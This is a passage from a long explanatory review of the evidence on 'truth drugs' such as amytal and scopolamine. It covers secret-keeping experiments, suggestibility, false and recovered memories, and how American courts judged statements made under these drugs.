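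The evidence that lorazepam helps people disclose or remember things is much weaker than the evidence for its effects on movement and speech. *First Reported Case of Lorazepam-Assisted Interview in a Young Indian Female* (Mushtaq, Shoib and colleagues, 2014) describes a 16-year-old with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person seems to have more than one identity, and reports that she improved rapidly after the interview. The study had one patient and no sham injection, so it could not separate the drug's effect from the effect of the attention and the occasion. Dysken's trial had addressed this problem 35 years earlier.

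### The effect of expecting a truth drug

Dysken's saline interviews were moderately useful. The patients may have talked because they thought they had received a drug that makes people talk, or because a doctor questioned them at length. Telling these explanations apart would require another group who had the same interview without an injection.

Gottschalk considered the reverse of a placebo, giving people an active drug without their knowledge, which he called silent administration. In theory, the effect of a silent dose equals the effect of an announced dose minus the effect of expecting the drug. Doctors could then compare four groups, in which people did or did not receive the drug and did or did not believe they had, but they would have to drug some people secretly.

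Expectation could also account for part of any advantage of amytal over saline. Poole, Wuerz and Agrawal (2010), in *Abreaction for conversion disorder*, point out that feeling drowsy or strange can convince a patient that something is happening and so strengthen his expectations. A patient on saline feels nothing unusual and may conclude that he was given the placebo. Another sedative, one not reputed to make people talk, would be a stricter control.

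Poole and colleagues reviewed drug interviews for conversion disorder, the modern name for much of what doctors once called hysteria. They found 55 papers, none with a suitable control group. Among 116 individual patients, 79% recovered, though the true rate may be lower because doctors seldom write up their failures. Of the 48 patients whose doctors told them during the interview that their symptoms would go away, 92% recovered. The odds of recovery were about four times as high with such suggestions as without, though the confidence interval runs from 1.35 to 13.5.

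One trial in the review comes close to isolating the effect of suggestion. Hafeiz randomly assigned patients to electrical stimulation, a sleep-inducing machine, an injection of the stimulant methylphenidate, or amytal, and combined the treatments with suggestion. More than 80% recovered with each of the first three. These have little in common physically, so the most likely explanation is that the suggestion worked or that the patients would have recovered anyway. Only one of five patients recovered on amytal before Hafeiz dropped it, but five patients are too few to show that the drug was worse.

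Expecting a drug to work can also make a person feel free to speak. Someone who has promised to keep a secret, or is ashamed of it, can tell himself and others that the drug made him talk. Gottschalk wrote that drugs may provide "the needed excuse and relief from personal responsibility". The CIA's KUBARK interrogation manual took the same view, according to Bryn Mawr College's exhibit *Intelligence & Warfare*, treating drugs mainly as an excuse that helps move a prisoner "from resistance to cooperation". Salt water gives the prisoner the same excuse if he believes it is a drug.

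How many people would take the excuse is unknown. Gottschalk cited findings that 30 to 50% of people get relief from an inert medicine, and supposed that a placebo would make interrogation easier about as often. But those figures came from patients who wanted their symptoms to stop, whereas a prisoner may badly want the drug to fail. Motives can change a drug's effect, as they did in another experiment he describes. Hill and colleagues gave former narcotic addicts 250 milligrams of pentobarbital, another barbiturate, and timed their reactions. The drug slowed them when they had received a fixed reward of morphine a week earlier, and sped them up when the size of the reward depended on their speed.

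A willingness to talk also doesn't make what people say accurate. Assefi and Garry (2003), in *Absolut® Memory Distortions*, gave people plain tonic water, told half of them that it contained vodka, and then tested their memory as eyewitnesses to an event. Those who thought they had drunk vodka were more easily swayed by misleading information about the event and more confident in their answers. People presumably expect alcohol to blur their memory and a truth drug to sharpen it, so a sham truth drug might not make them more open to misleading information. It could still make them more confident, because a patient who believes that the injection brings out the truth has a reason to trust whatever comes to mind.

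## Experiments on keeping a secret under the drug

Neither Dysken nor McCall could tell whether amytal brought out the truth, because nobody knew in advance what information the patients had. A few other researchers avoided this problem by questioning people about something they had agreed to hide. In the two experiments of this kind that used barbiturates, most subjects kept their secrets. A study of soldiers facing real charges produced many more confessions, at least one of them false.

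### Early tests of scopolamine

A 1924 test of scopolamine on reporters in New Orleans came closest to clearly showing that a truth drug could work. The Psychologist notes that The New York Times ran the story under the headline "'Truth Serum' Test Proves Its Power". But the drug may simply have made the reporters forget the lies they had memorised, and they also had a better story if it worked.

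A test at Northwestern University's crime laboratory some seven years later was better controlled. According to *"Twilight Sleep" Tests*, a 1931 report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, the subjects were about a dozen people, mostly laboratory staff and psychology students. Before receiving scopolamine and morphine, they wrote down true answers to a set of questions and sealed them in an envelope. The questioner did not know the answers, so he could not lead anyone towards them. Under the drug, 80% of the subjects' answers were true.

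Clarence Muehlberger, the laboratory's assistant director, blamed the other 20% on subjects who had not had enough of the drug. He may have been right about some of them, but unless he could identify those subjects before opening the envelopes, he could have explained away any result the same way. The 80% is also hard to interpret, because nobody asked the same people the same questions sober, and people answer most questions about themselves truthfully when they have no reason to lie. The Chronicle reports that the drug broke down the subjects' "resolutions" to lie, but not how many questions they had resolved to lie about.

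### Nine volunteers at Yale

Redlich, Ravitz and Dession published a much better test of amytal in *Narcoanalysis and Truth* (1951). Their nine subjects were students and professional people, "some normal, some slightly neurotic" according to Time magazine. Each told one examiner about a real episode that still caused shame or guilt, then invented a cover story to hide it. A second examiner, who knew only the rough theme of the episode, gave the subject amytal and cross-examined him on the cover story.

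One graduate student felt guilty because his hard-up parents had saved money for his education and he was spending it on political causes. His cover story was that he had paid for his girlfriend's abortion, and he kept to it under amytal. An examiner who could not learn the truth might well have counted this interview as a success for the drug, because the student's deliberate lie sounded like a painful admission.

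Two later accounts of the study count the results differently.

| Result under amytal | Gottschalk | The Psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the cover story | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Gave part of the true story | 1 | 4 |
| Gave the true story | 2 | 2 |

The Psychologist describes the graduate student and then "three other" subjects who held out, which would make ten people in all, but the student was probably one of the three. The accounts still disagree on how many subjects partly gave themselves away, perhaps because this is a matter of judgement. Gottschalk reports that nearly every cover story contained some of the guilt from the true one, so a reader who already knew the secret could find traces of it in most of them. He adds that nobody could have worked out the true story from what a subject said under the drug unless the subject confessed it. An interrogator would therefore have learned the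 secret in two cases out of nine, and the accounts agree on that number.

Two out of nine is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 60%. We also don't know how much of the 22% was due to amytal, because the experiment had no group that went through the same cross-examination sober. Some people will abandon a cover story under persistent questioning, especially if they have just told the truth to the questioner's colleague. A second group of nine, questioned without an injection, would have tested Inbau and MacDonald's belief that people who confess under the drug would have talked anyway.

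Redlich and his colleagues were more interested in who confessed. The healthiest subjects lied best, and the guilt-ridden ones had more trouble lying. The researchers concluded that "the essential powers forcing us to confess or to resist are within us." How well the results support this depends on whether partial disclosures count as failures to keep the secret. If they do, the three people who kept their stories intact were also the three healthiest of the nine, according to The Psychologist's account, which would happen by chance one time in 84. If only full confessions count, there is almost no evidence for the conclusion. Both people who confessed fully were among the six more troubled subjects, but two people picked at random from the nine would both come from that group 42% of the time.

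According to Bimmerle, neurotic subjects with a strong unconscious wish to punish themselves confessed more easily, but they also tended to confess to offences they had never committed. The people most susceptible to the drug therefore seem to have been the most likely to confess falsely, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to use it on them.

Redlich's design could not show how often that happens to someone with nothing to hide, because every subject had a secret. It therefore gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio's numerator but not its denominator.

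### Twenty students and eleven drugs

Clark and Beecher extended the Yale experiment in *Psychopharmacological Studies on Suppression* (1957). They paid twenty male college students to withhold information through sessions of four to eight hours. The drugs, given alone and in combination, included amytal, two other barbiturates, alcohol, scopolamine, morphine, amphetamine and mescaline.

Each student had to keep three kinds of secret. Two were personal facts, such as his birthplace or his mother's maiden name, and another was an invented military secret that a research assistant had given him, such as "The troops are arriving Tuesday afternoon". He also had to hide a guilty experience behind a cover story, as Redlich's subjects had done. He wrote everything down beforehand and left it with a technician. Afterward, he had to reveal the hidden information so that somebody could compare it with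 the written version.

That last step answers the objection to the New Orleans test, because a student who could still state the secret afterwards had not kept it merely by forgetting it. The planted secret also made this a known-answer test, like those researchers now run on language models.

The doses were large enough to make some students delirious, panicky or nearly comatose. None revealed the military secret, and none revealed a personal fact when asked for it. Gottschalk reports that as long as the students could hear the questioner, they recognised which questions concerned the hidden information and avoided answering them. This is hard to reconcile with House's theory of automatic replies.

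On two occasions, students heavily intoxicated with scopolamine and thiopental did let slip the name of a close relative that they were supposed to withhold. (The Psychologist's account omits these slips and says that nobody disclosed the personal item.) Both students were rambling at the time, and nobody had asked for the name. The researchers could recognise the slips because they had the names written down. A real interrogator would have heard a name among a great deal of other talk, with no way to tell that it was the one he wanted.

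Two students under thiopental also changed their cover stories enough to reveal the true ones. Gottschalk describes these two as more neurotic than the others and says their true stories centred on unresolved guilt, which fits the Yale result. The other students repeated their cover stories very accurately whenever they could talk coherently.

Brussel and colleagues argued in 1954 that methamphetamine makes a lying psychopath talk so fast that he has no time to think, a claim Gottschalk called extravagant. Clark and Beecher's students received methamphetamine among the other drugs and still kept the military secret. They were not psychopaths and may have had different doses, but haste alone evidently did not make them reveal it.

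Even so, twenty students are too few to show that such secrets are safe, since no disclosures in a group that size is compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to about 17%. Gottschalk also does not break the results down by drug, so the rate for amytal alone is even less certain.

The usual complaint about both experiments is that the stakes were low. Gottschalk thought the students might have held out because they felt secure with a responsible physician. A frightened, exhausted prisoner who is alone might do worse. But the students also had very little to lose by talking. Their pay, their pride in their willpower and their belief that the experiment mattered were enough to keep nearly all of them from giving up their secrets during hours of heavy intoxication, and a spy or a murderer has far stronger reasons to keep quiet. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that a healthy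 person who wants to keep a secret can do so under these drugs, but poor evidence about someone who is under threat or half wants to confess.

### Soldiers facing charges

Gerson and Victoroff had already questioned people with more to lose. Their *Experimental Investigation into the Validity of Confessions Obtained under Sodium Amytal Narcosis* (1948) covers 17 soldiers with charges against them, all psychiatric patients at Tilton General Hospital in Fort Dix, New Jersey. The soldiers learned of the injection only a few minutes beforehand, and some flatly refused it. Gottschalk nevertheless repeats the claim that the men consented, while Bimmerle says the doctor told them they had no choice.

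The doctors promised the soldiers that nothing they said would help to prosecute them. Soldiers who believed this had less to fear than a suspect in a police station, so the stakes were lower than they seem, even in these interviews. But those who doubted the promise had good reason to be guarded with the doctor, and Gerson and Victoroff listed poor rapport among the things that spoiled the confessions.

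The Psychologist describes the soldiers as known to be guilty. If that were true of every charge, the study would be a known-answer test with real crimes. But in one of Bimmerle's examples, the soldier whose false robbery confession MacDonald cited had only bought goods from the robbers. This connection makes the case more troubling, because he probably knew details of the crime that a stranger would not, and a detective who tested the confession by asking for them might have been convinced.

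Other statements were further from reality. One man said he had a child who did not exist. Another threatened to kill his stepfather on sight, though the stepfather had been dead for a year. The doctors could recognise much of the near-delirious talk as such, but in some cases they had to consult other sources to tell truth from fantasy. The men lost their sense of time, so the dates and places they gave were unreliable and often contradictory. Some confused what had happened with what they had feared, and so hid the truth without meaning to.

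The next day, when the soldiers were awake, the doctors interviewed them again and brought up what they had said under the drug. Nine men agreed that their confessions were true. Eight withdrew theirs and went back to their earlier accounts.

A man's agreement with his own earlier statement does not corroborate it, so nine in 17, or 53%, cannot be read as an accuracy rate. A guilty soldier may well withdraw a true confession once the drug has worn off, and a confused one may accept a false confession because he cannot remember the interview and the doctor has just told him what he said. The promise about prosecution also made it less risky to agree. The number of true confessions could have been much lower or higher than nine, and an investigator would have needed witnesses, records or stolen property to settle each case.

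All 17 soldiers seem to have confessed to something. Gerson and Victoroff did not question a comparison group of innocent soldiers in the same way, so it is unclear whether innocent soldiers would also have confessed.

Gerson and Victoroff judged the method successful at revealing deception, but they did not think its results reliable enough for a court without further investigation. Although they had spent longer with each subject than most police doctors could, they admitted that they could not tell when a patient's recollections turned into fantasy, or whether a man who seemed deeply drugged was pretending. When a patient told two contradictory stories under amytal, they needed outside inquiries to find out which was true.

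### Believing the secret is out

Many of the Fort Dix soldiers became suspicious as the drug wore off and realised that the doctor was asking about their secrets. Some grew so angry that the staff had to restrain them. Several assumed that the doctor had already tricked them into confessing. According to Bimmerle, these men admitted their guilt and challenged him to "do something about it".

Bimmerle thought the subject's mistaken belief that he had already told everything was one of the drug's most exploitable effects, since it could produce a genuine confession even when he disliked and distrusted the questioner. The drug leaves a gap in memory, so the subject has to guess what he said. If he guesses that he told everything, he has little reason to keep denying it. At Fort Dix the doctors sometimes encouraged this guess by falsely telling a half-awake patient that he had already confessed.

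A confession of this kind comes from a belief about the drug. The drug contributes by causing the amnesia and making the belief plausible, but it need not have lowered the person's inhibitions. Someone who counted confessions after the injection would attribute them all to lowered inhibitions, including those that a sleeping pill and the same lie might have produced.

It is hard to say whether such a confession deserves more trust than one mumbled in half-sleep. The speaker is more awake and better understands what he is saying. The trick should also work better on the guilty, because an innocent man has no secret to think he has given away and should be baffled when told he has confessed. But an innocent man is also groggy and cannot remember the past hour, and a doctor is telling him as a fact that he has admitted the crime, so he might start to doubt himself. Gerson and Victoroff's study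 cannot show how often that happens, because finding out would require testing men known to be innocent.

Bimmerle saw that the mistaken belief could be corrected. A subject who knows he will wake with an exaggerated idea of what he has revealed can decide in advance to deny having said anything. If that is right, a few minutes' explanation would remove one of the method's main sources of confessions without changing the drug's effect on the brain.

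### The reviews of 1961

In his 1961 chapter, Gottschalk found only four studies of drug-induced confessions worth reporting, by Redlich, by Gerson and Victoroff, by Clark and Beecher, and by Morris, who studied soldiers who faked disabilities. He concluded that drugs, particularly amytal, can break down a person's resistance to revealing what he is consciously withholding, but that the interrogator has "no easy assurance" that the information is accurate. A person who stays silent under the drug may still have something to tell.

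Everything he reviewed supports the warning about accuracy. His statement that drugs can break resistance has weaker support, because Clark and Beecher's students mostly resisted, and in the other studies nobody knows how many subjects would have talked without an injection. It is safer to conclude that some people gave up secrets while drugged, and that those burdened by guilt were probably more likely to.

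Gottschalk also cited two writers from the book *Police Drugs* who disagreed about the value of confessions made under drugs. Jean Rolin called them valueless from a medical standpoint. E. V. Saher agreed that a confession need not be true and that silence does not prove innocence, but he thought many of the confessions were true and often yielded facts useful to the prosecutor. The Denver suspect's story led to a body, so Saher's position is reasonable if the police treat a confession as a lead, but it is dangerous if they stop investigating once they have one.

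Bimmerle's survey for the CIA reached much the same conclusion in the same year. He wrote that even under the best conditions the drugs would produce talk contaminated by deception, fantasy and garbled speech. The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Bimmerle relied on an earlier version of Gottschalk's. He also left out Clark and Beecher, so his experimental case for resistance rested on the nine volunteers at Yale.

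Bimmerle went further than Gottschalk, arguing that anyone who can withstand ordinary intensive interrogation can probably also hold out under barbiturates. Clark and Beecher's results fit this prediction, as does the opinion of the two-thirds of psychiatrists who told Geis and Kamm that a subject could quite possibly control the interview. But the prediction concerns people held by hostile interrogators, and Bimmerle noted that nearly all the evidence came from patients and volunteers who trusted the doctor. He saw an "acute need" for controlled experiments.

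Gottschalk was confident enough to advise servicemen on what to do if an enemy drugged them. He wrote that they should know that a drug cannot by itself force them to tell the truth, and that any strange sensations will pass. He suggested that they pretend to be drowsy and disoriented early on, tell contradictory stories and indulge in fantasies, "the more lurid the better". This advice assumes that the interrogator cannot tell pretended confusion from real confusion. Gerson and Victoroff had admitted, after questioning 17 men, that they could not.

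## Evidence that the drug invites suggestion and false memory

When a soldier at Fort Dix talked about a child he did not have, his doctors could establish that the statement was false, but not why he had made it. The usual explanation, that amytal makes people suggestible, combines three different claims. A drugged person may accept what the questioner implies. He may invent things to fill gaps in his memory, even when nobody has hinted at an answer. He may also remember the invention as a real event after the drug has worn off. If he agrees with a leading question and soon forgets it, that is evidence only of suggestibility.

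Experimenters have tested whether amytal makes people more suggestible. The evidence on whether people invent things under the drug consists of one comparison between people with and without brain disease and a great deal of clinical observation. The claim that amytal leaves people with lasting false memories rests on clinical opinion and case histories, and the experiments that support it used hypnosis and other drugs, not amytal.

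### Measuring suggestibility

Doctors often said that drugged patients were suggestible, and Bimmerle found many warnings about this in the literature. In *States of Heightened Suggestibility*, Eysenck and Rees (1945) tested whether sodium amytal and nitrous oxide (laughing gas) increased suggestibility, in experiments at Mill Hill Emergency Hospital in London. *The neurochemistry of hypnotic suggestion* later cited their experiments as early evidence that amytal does increase it.

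The relevance of this to interrogation depends on the kind of suggestibility involved. Sjoberg and Hollister (1965), in *The Effects of Psychotomimetic Drugs on Primary Suggestibility*, blamed much of the confusion in earlier drug studies on a failure to distinguish the kinds. Primary suggestibility means making a movement or having a sensation because someone keeps saying it will happen. Secondary suggestibility has more to do with a person's expectations and need to conform.

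In the 1940s Eysenck relied heavily on body sway to measure primary suggestibility. The subject stands with his eyes closed while a voice repeatedly tells him he is falling, and the experimenter measures how far he sways. Amytal impairs coordination, so people sway more even in silence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sober man sways 2 centimetres in silence and 5 with the voice, and that on amytal he sways 6 in silence and 9 with the voice. His score rises from 5 to 9, but the suggestion adds 3 centimetres both times. The experimenter can subtract the sway in silence, but this may not fully correct the score, because a man with poor balance may also lean further in response to the same suggestion.

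Sjoberg and Hollister avoided relying on one movement by using a scale of 17 suggestions of increasing difficulty. They gave it to 24 men before and after LSD, mescaline, psilocybin and a mixture of the three, a week apart, and neither the men nor the experimenters knew which drug they were using. The average score started at about 3.5. It rose by 2.2 points on mescaline, 1.5 on LSD and 1.4 on the mixture, compared with 1.9 when the same men later underwent hypnosis. On psilocybin it rose by only 0.1. Sjoberg and Hollister argued that expectation could not explain all of the increases, since the men would have expected something from psilocybin too. (Psilocybin acts for a shorter time than the others, so it may have been wearing off when they tested for it two to three hours after the dose.)

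These drugs are not sedatives, so we can't infer amytal's effect from the scores. The scores do show that a drug can raise primary suggestibility about as much as hypnosis does, and that a strong drug does not necessarily do so.

Even a sound measurement of primary suggestibility would be limited evidence about interrogation, because leaning when told to lean is very different from agreeing that one stole some money. Psychologists have since developed tests that more closely resemble an interrogation. In the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, the subject hears a short story and then answers questions about it, many of which imply things that were not in the story. Because the experimenter knows the story, he can count how often the subject accepts these suggestions.

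### The burning tank

William Sargant, the British psychiatrist who invented scenes for his patients to relive, persuaded them of much more than a loss of balance. His *Battle for the Mind* (1957) describes a soldier from a tank regiment who reached emotional collapse only when Sargant and his colleagues convinced him that he was trapped in a burning tank and had to get out. This had never happened to him, though Sargant supposed he must have feared it throughout the campaign.

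The soldier was under ether, however. Sargant and his colleagues had begun using ether in 1944 and found that in most cases it released far more excitement than barbiturates did. Another of their patients described being under mortar fire while on a barbiturate, showed very little emotion, and was no better the next morning. That afternoon he told the story again under ether, panicked, tried to tear off the mask, and got up smiling. Bimmerle drew on Sargant's practice to suggest that a drugged prisoner might talk freely to an interrogator who played the part of a relative or a superior officer. Because Sargant's most vivid example involved ether, it supports that idea only indirectly for amytal.

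It also provides little evidence about memory. Sargant reports that such patients collapsed and then improved, but not whether the tank soldier still believed in the fire when he woke up. People can be terrified by a scene, as in a nightmare, and know soon afterwards that it was not real.

### Filling gaps without a hint

Careful wording of questions cannot prevent a patient from inventing things on his own. Leo, Bruno and Proietti (2025), in *Remembering what did not happen*, distinguish spontaneous confabulation from the kind provoked by a question, such as one about a particular birthday. Most of the inventions that doctors reported in patients under amytal came up during questioning, so it is hard to know which kind they were.

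*Changes in Symbolic Expression with Amytal Sodium* provides the best evidence on this point. It appears to be one of the studies behind Weinstein's finding that some brain-damaged patients became disoriented and denied being ill under the drug. It compared 50 patients with brain disease to about as many people with similar disabilities but no brain disease. None of the people without brain disease became disoriented, misidentified the examiners or denied their illness, although they began to talk about illness as if it were someone else's.

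Amytal alone therefore does not commonly make people invent things on this scale. With no cases among about 50 people, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The questions were also easy, since they were about the room and the people in it. Someone who can still say he is in hospital may have much more trouble recalling where he was on a night two years ago, and nobody in the room can correct a wrong answer. The soldiers at Fort Dix had no reported brain disease, yet some produced near-delirious fantasies after longer questioning in a deeper state.

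### Recovered memories

By the 1990s, psychologists and psychiatrists were arguing over whether people can repress a trauma for years and then recover an accurate memory of it in therapy. Some therapists used amytal to recover such memories, which led to lawsuits such as the Ramona case in California. In *"Truth Serum" and "Recovered Memories" of Sexual Abuse*, Piper (1993) reviewed the medical literature to see whether amytal interviews gave reliable information about adults who said they had recovered memories of childhood abuse. Piper found that no investigator who had performed the interviews endorsed them as a way to recover accurate memories, and concluded that they had no legitimate use in such cases.

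The people who performed the interviews had the most reason to recommend them, so their silence on this point is some evidence. But it is only evidence about opinions, and does not show what percentage of memories were false or whether the same patients would have made fewer mistakes sober.

The psychologists Lilienfeld and Loftus (1998), in *Repressed memories and World War II*, cite Piper for the claim that barbiturates "markedly increase" false memories and factual distortions, though they call the data limited. In the passage they quote, Piper writes more cautiously that memories that come up under amytal are likely to mix fact and fantasy, in proportions nobody can determine without outside verification. They also quote Sargant and his colleague Eliot Slater, who wrote in 1941 that such information would often be "a mixture of truth and fantasy" and would need sifting, so doctors had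 evidently noticed the problem early in the war. Showing that the drug increases the amount of fantasy would require comparing amytal interviews with sober ones about independently recorded events.

Lilienfeld and Loftus were answering Karon and Widener, who had argued in 1997 that wartime psychiatry provided ample proof of repression. Soldiers had recovered memories of combat, often under hypnosis or pentothal, and their symptoms had gone away. Karon and Widener accepted that these methods could make a patient more suggestible, but thought the danger of creating false memories was never serious because the therapist often knew from other people what had happened.

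This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a therapist might lead a patient into pure fiction, but it makes a different error more likely. A therapist who knows that a shell hit the truck may steer the patient towards saying so, and the patient may then say something correct without remembering it. Lilienfeld and Loftus found an example among the six cases of Fisher, a wartime psychiatrist on whom Karon and Widener relied. Fisher sometimes described to his hypnotised patient, in detail, the situation the man had been in, then told him to relive it. A patient who afterwards gave the right details could have got them from Fisher. Lilienfeld and Loftus also say that outside evidence corroborated virtually none of the memories in Fisher's series.

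Karon and Widener's example was a veteran with a paralysed arm who, after six months of treatment, recalled surviving a plane crash and dragging the pilot to safety. He had received a medal for it, so there is good reason to believe the crash happened. But he recovered the memory in psychoanalysis, and he and everyone around him could have learned about the crash from the medal without his remembering it. His partial recovery doesn't show that the memory was genuine either, since wartime patients also improved after reliving scenes that their doctors had made up.

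*Accuracy, timing and circumstances of disclosure in therapy* (Dalenberg, 1996) offers better evidence for the defenders. Seventeen patients who had recovered memories of abuse in therapy took part in a search for evidence for or against those memories. The recovered memories were as accurate as the memories of abuse the patients had always had. This counts against the view that a memory is false just because it came back in therapy. However, seventeen people who agree to have their memories checked may not be typical, and the comparison concerns therapy in general, so it does not show that memories recovered after an amytal injection and leading questions would be equally accurate.

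*More Questions About Recovered Memories*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, objects that when Chu and colleagues reported frequent corroboration, they relied on patients who said they had found it. The evidence included physical scars, which people have also offered as proof of alien abduction.

### A belief without a memory

For *A Case Study on Drug-Assisted Psychotherapy and Recovering and Retracting Beliefs*, Otgaar, Kloft-Heller and colleagues (2025) had the psychiatrist's own notes, which most accounts of this kind lack. Their subject, a British man they call JK, lost his father at 12 and saw a psychiatrist from about 18 for anxiety and facial flushing. JK says he spoke well of his father at first. The psychiatrist told him that his problems came from repressed memories of abuse by his father, and injected amytal to bring them out.

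No memories of abuse came, but JK saw images of wolves, which he says the psychiatrist took to mean that other men might have been involved in organised abuse. JK came to believe that his father had abused him, and telling his mother and brother damaged his relationships with both. Years later his brother showed him a 1998 newspaper article about psychiatrists who had implanted false memories, and he gave up the belief.

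Otgaar and colleagues examined 143 documents from his medical files and judged 80 relevant, all of which fitted his account. One of the 15 documents from the psychiatrist is a plan to use narcoanalysis "to uncover some traumas", and in another he writes that he will be "seeking to extract the traumas from his childhood". According to a later note, they had uncovered a history of emotional, physical and sexual abuse.

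The notes document JK's treatment, but they are much weaker evidence that the abuse never happened. Otgaar and colleagues base that conclusion on JK's retraction, his brother's doubts and the absence of any memory of abuse before therapy. They also cannot isolate the effect of amytal, because the psychiatrist had JK taking several other drugs, including the sedatives diazepam and temazepam, and spent a long time telling him what he was going to find. People can come to accept such an idea without a truth drug. In a survey of 40 people who had retracted claims of abuse, 33 said that the therapist had suggested the idea.

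JK did not remember any abuse, even under a barbiturate and with a psychiatrist who was sure it had happened. Otgaar and colleagues point to a theory in which a person first finds an event plausible, then believes that it happened, and only then may begin to remember it. JK stopped at belief, which was enough to make him accuse his father. To an outsider, an accusation based on a belief can look just like one based on a memory.

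### How a suggestion could become a memory

Psychologists explain many false memories as failures of source monitoring, which means keeping track of where an idea came from. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) describes the theory that these failures happen when people mistake something they only thought or imagined for something they perceived. Leo and colleagues list conditions that encourage the mistake, including leading questions, social pressure, expectation and imagining an event, which makes people more confident that it took place.

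An amytal interview can create all of these conditions. The doctor asks a question that implies an answer, and the patient pictures that answer. If he were sober, he might notice that the picture came from the question, but the drug has dulled his judgement, and his faith in the injection gives him a reason to trust the picture.

The drug cannot have changed how the patient stored his childhood memories, but because he forgets the interview, he may not know afterwards who first mentioned the abuse. But the amnesia should also make some false memories less likely to last. If he imagines a scene under amytal and forgets the whole interview, he forgets the scene too, unless somebody brings it up again. Whether a false memory lasts would then depend heavily on what the therapist says over the following days and weeks, when the patient is sober.

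This account is plausible, and experiments support parts of it, but their participants had not taken amytal. The largest body of evidence concerns hypnosis. Lilienfeld and Loftus cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which hypnotised people formed more false memories after misinformation and leading questions than unhypnotised people did. Other studies found that hypnosis made people more confident in their memories but not more accurate. Leo and colleagues are less categorical, because some studies have found that hypnosis helps memory, but they too warn that using it to take people back to earlier events can produce false memories.

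Hypnosis reproduces the setting of an amytal interview well, with its relaxed subject, confident questioner and promise of hidden memories, but it is a poor substitute for a barbiturate because it involves no drug. The increase in confidence is a particular worry because confidence can help identify accurate memories. In Dalenberg's study, patients were more likely to be confident of the recovered memories that evidence later supported. That difference would disappear if a procedure made people confident of every memory.

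Research on habitual drug and alcohol use is much less relevant because it concerns the effects of years of use, whereas a patient in an amytal interview may have taken the drug for the first time ten minutes earlier. Caetano and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, ten of them on alcoholics or heavy drinkers. In a common test, people study a list such as "bed, rest, dream" and are later asked whether they remember "sleep", which was not on it. Only one study found a significant difference between people with a history of substance abuse and others in how often they falsely remembered these closely related words. In most studies that looked at other kinds of wrong item, people with such a history made significantly more errors.

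Benzodiazepines, which have largely replaced amytal, are a closer substitute. *The neurochemistry of hypnotic suggestion* describes people who abuse them acting almost automatically, becoming more suggestible and often remembering nothing afterwards, but these observations had no placebo comparison. Otgaar and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment suggesting that a single dose can make people more likely to say they recollect events from their own lives, including events that did not happen. If amytal works the same way, a doctor would hear more memories after the injection, but the likelihood ratio would improve only if true memories increased by a larger factor than false ones.

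## How courts have judged drug-induced statements

Judges have refused to admit statements made under truth drugs on two grounds. One is that the statements are unreliable, because drugged people can lie, guess or follow suggestions. The other is that they are compelled, because someone with a right to stay silent has been made to speak. Only the rulings on reliability help show whether the drug brings out the truth, because a court can exclude even a true confession if it was compelled. Those rulings depend on expert testimony, since courts don't run experiments.

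### The general-acceptance test

According to Geis and Kamm, American appeal judges first reacted with scorn. In *State v. Hudson* (1926), Judge Robert Franklin of Missouri called this kind of testimony "unworthy of serious consideration". He complained that nobody had told the court where the serum came from or how it was supposed to compel the truth, and he approved the trial judge's decision to exclude "this clap-trap". Franklin was right to ask for better evidence, because House was then campaigning for the police to use scopolamine routinely with little more to support him than the New Orleans test on newspaper reporters.

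No other truth-serum case reached the appeal courts for eleven years, but at least 25 did between 1950 and 1961. By then, judges had a standard to apply from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector. *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka*, a 2010 judgment by the Supreme Court of India on truth drugs and lie detectors, includes a history of the standard. The defendant in *Frye* had taken a test meant to detect deception from changes in blood pressure, and his lawyer wanted the scientist who ran it to testify. The court refused, holding that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before a jury can hear about its results.

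Under this test the judge has to find out whether the relevant specialists think a technique is sound, rather than decide that himself. This spares courts from settling scientific disputes they are poorly equipped to judge, but it makes the ruling depend on whether the specialists are right and whether the judge knows what they think.

In *Ramona v. Superior Court* (1997), a case concerning an amytal interview, the California Court of Appeal traced how American courts had applied the test to truth drugs. In *Lindsey v. United States* (1956), a jury had convicted a man of sexual offences against his 15-year-old adopted daughter. She had at one point withdrawn her accusations, and the defence used this against her. The prosecution responded with the results of an interview under sodium pentothal, and the psychiatrist who had given her the drug testified that it very reliably removed inhibitions.

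The federal appeal court reversed the conviction. It agreed that pentothal might be useful in a psychiatric examination, but found that specialists did not generally accept it as a "trustworthy truth-extracting procedure". According to a law review article the court quoted, drugged people confess only if they already have reasons to, some people lie under the drug, and others are so suggestible that they describe things they never did. The Yale researchers had reached much the same conclusion about confessions. A second article compared the injection to drinking a lot of bourbon in a tavern, which looks less scientific but may produce speech that is just as reliable.

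Pentothal could have removed the girl's inhibitions, as the psychiatrist in *Lindsey* said, without making her statements reliable. A jury could easily miss this, because saying that a drug removes inhibitions sounds like saying that it prevents lying. The court's reversal meant only that the prosecution could not use the pentothal interview to make the girl more believable, not that her accusation was false.

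Three years later, in *People v. Jones* (1959), the California Supreme Court grouped polygraphs with amytal and pentothal and excluded all three from criminal trials "because of a lack of scientific certainty about the results". The court did not mention *Frye*, but explained in 1966 that it had applied the *Frye* rule.

In *People v. Johnson* (1973), the trial judge let the jury see a videotape of the defendant's amytal interview, over the defence's objection. Other evidence showed unequivocally that the defendant had lied during the interview about being in his neighbour's home on the night in question. Two defence experts testified that truthfulness under amytal was "all or nothing", so one lie made the whole interview untrustworthy. Both stressed how suggestible a drugged person is, and one thought that knowing a charge was coming might have led the defendant to confess falsely. The prosecution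 did not try to prove that amytal interviews were reliable, and the appeal court held that admitting the tape was an error serious enough to reverse the conviction.

The court was right to exclude the tape on this evidence, but the "all or nothing" theory is doubtful. In one interview, MacDonald's suspect in Denver gave the true location of a grave and a false account of the murder. When a subject is caught in a lie, their other statements may still be true, so someone has to check each one separately.

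### The Ramona case

Most earlier cases concerned statements made under the drug. In *Ramona*, the court had to decide whether a witness who had once been interviewed under amytal could later testify, sober, to what she now sincerely believed.

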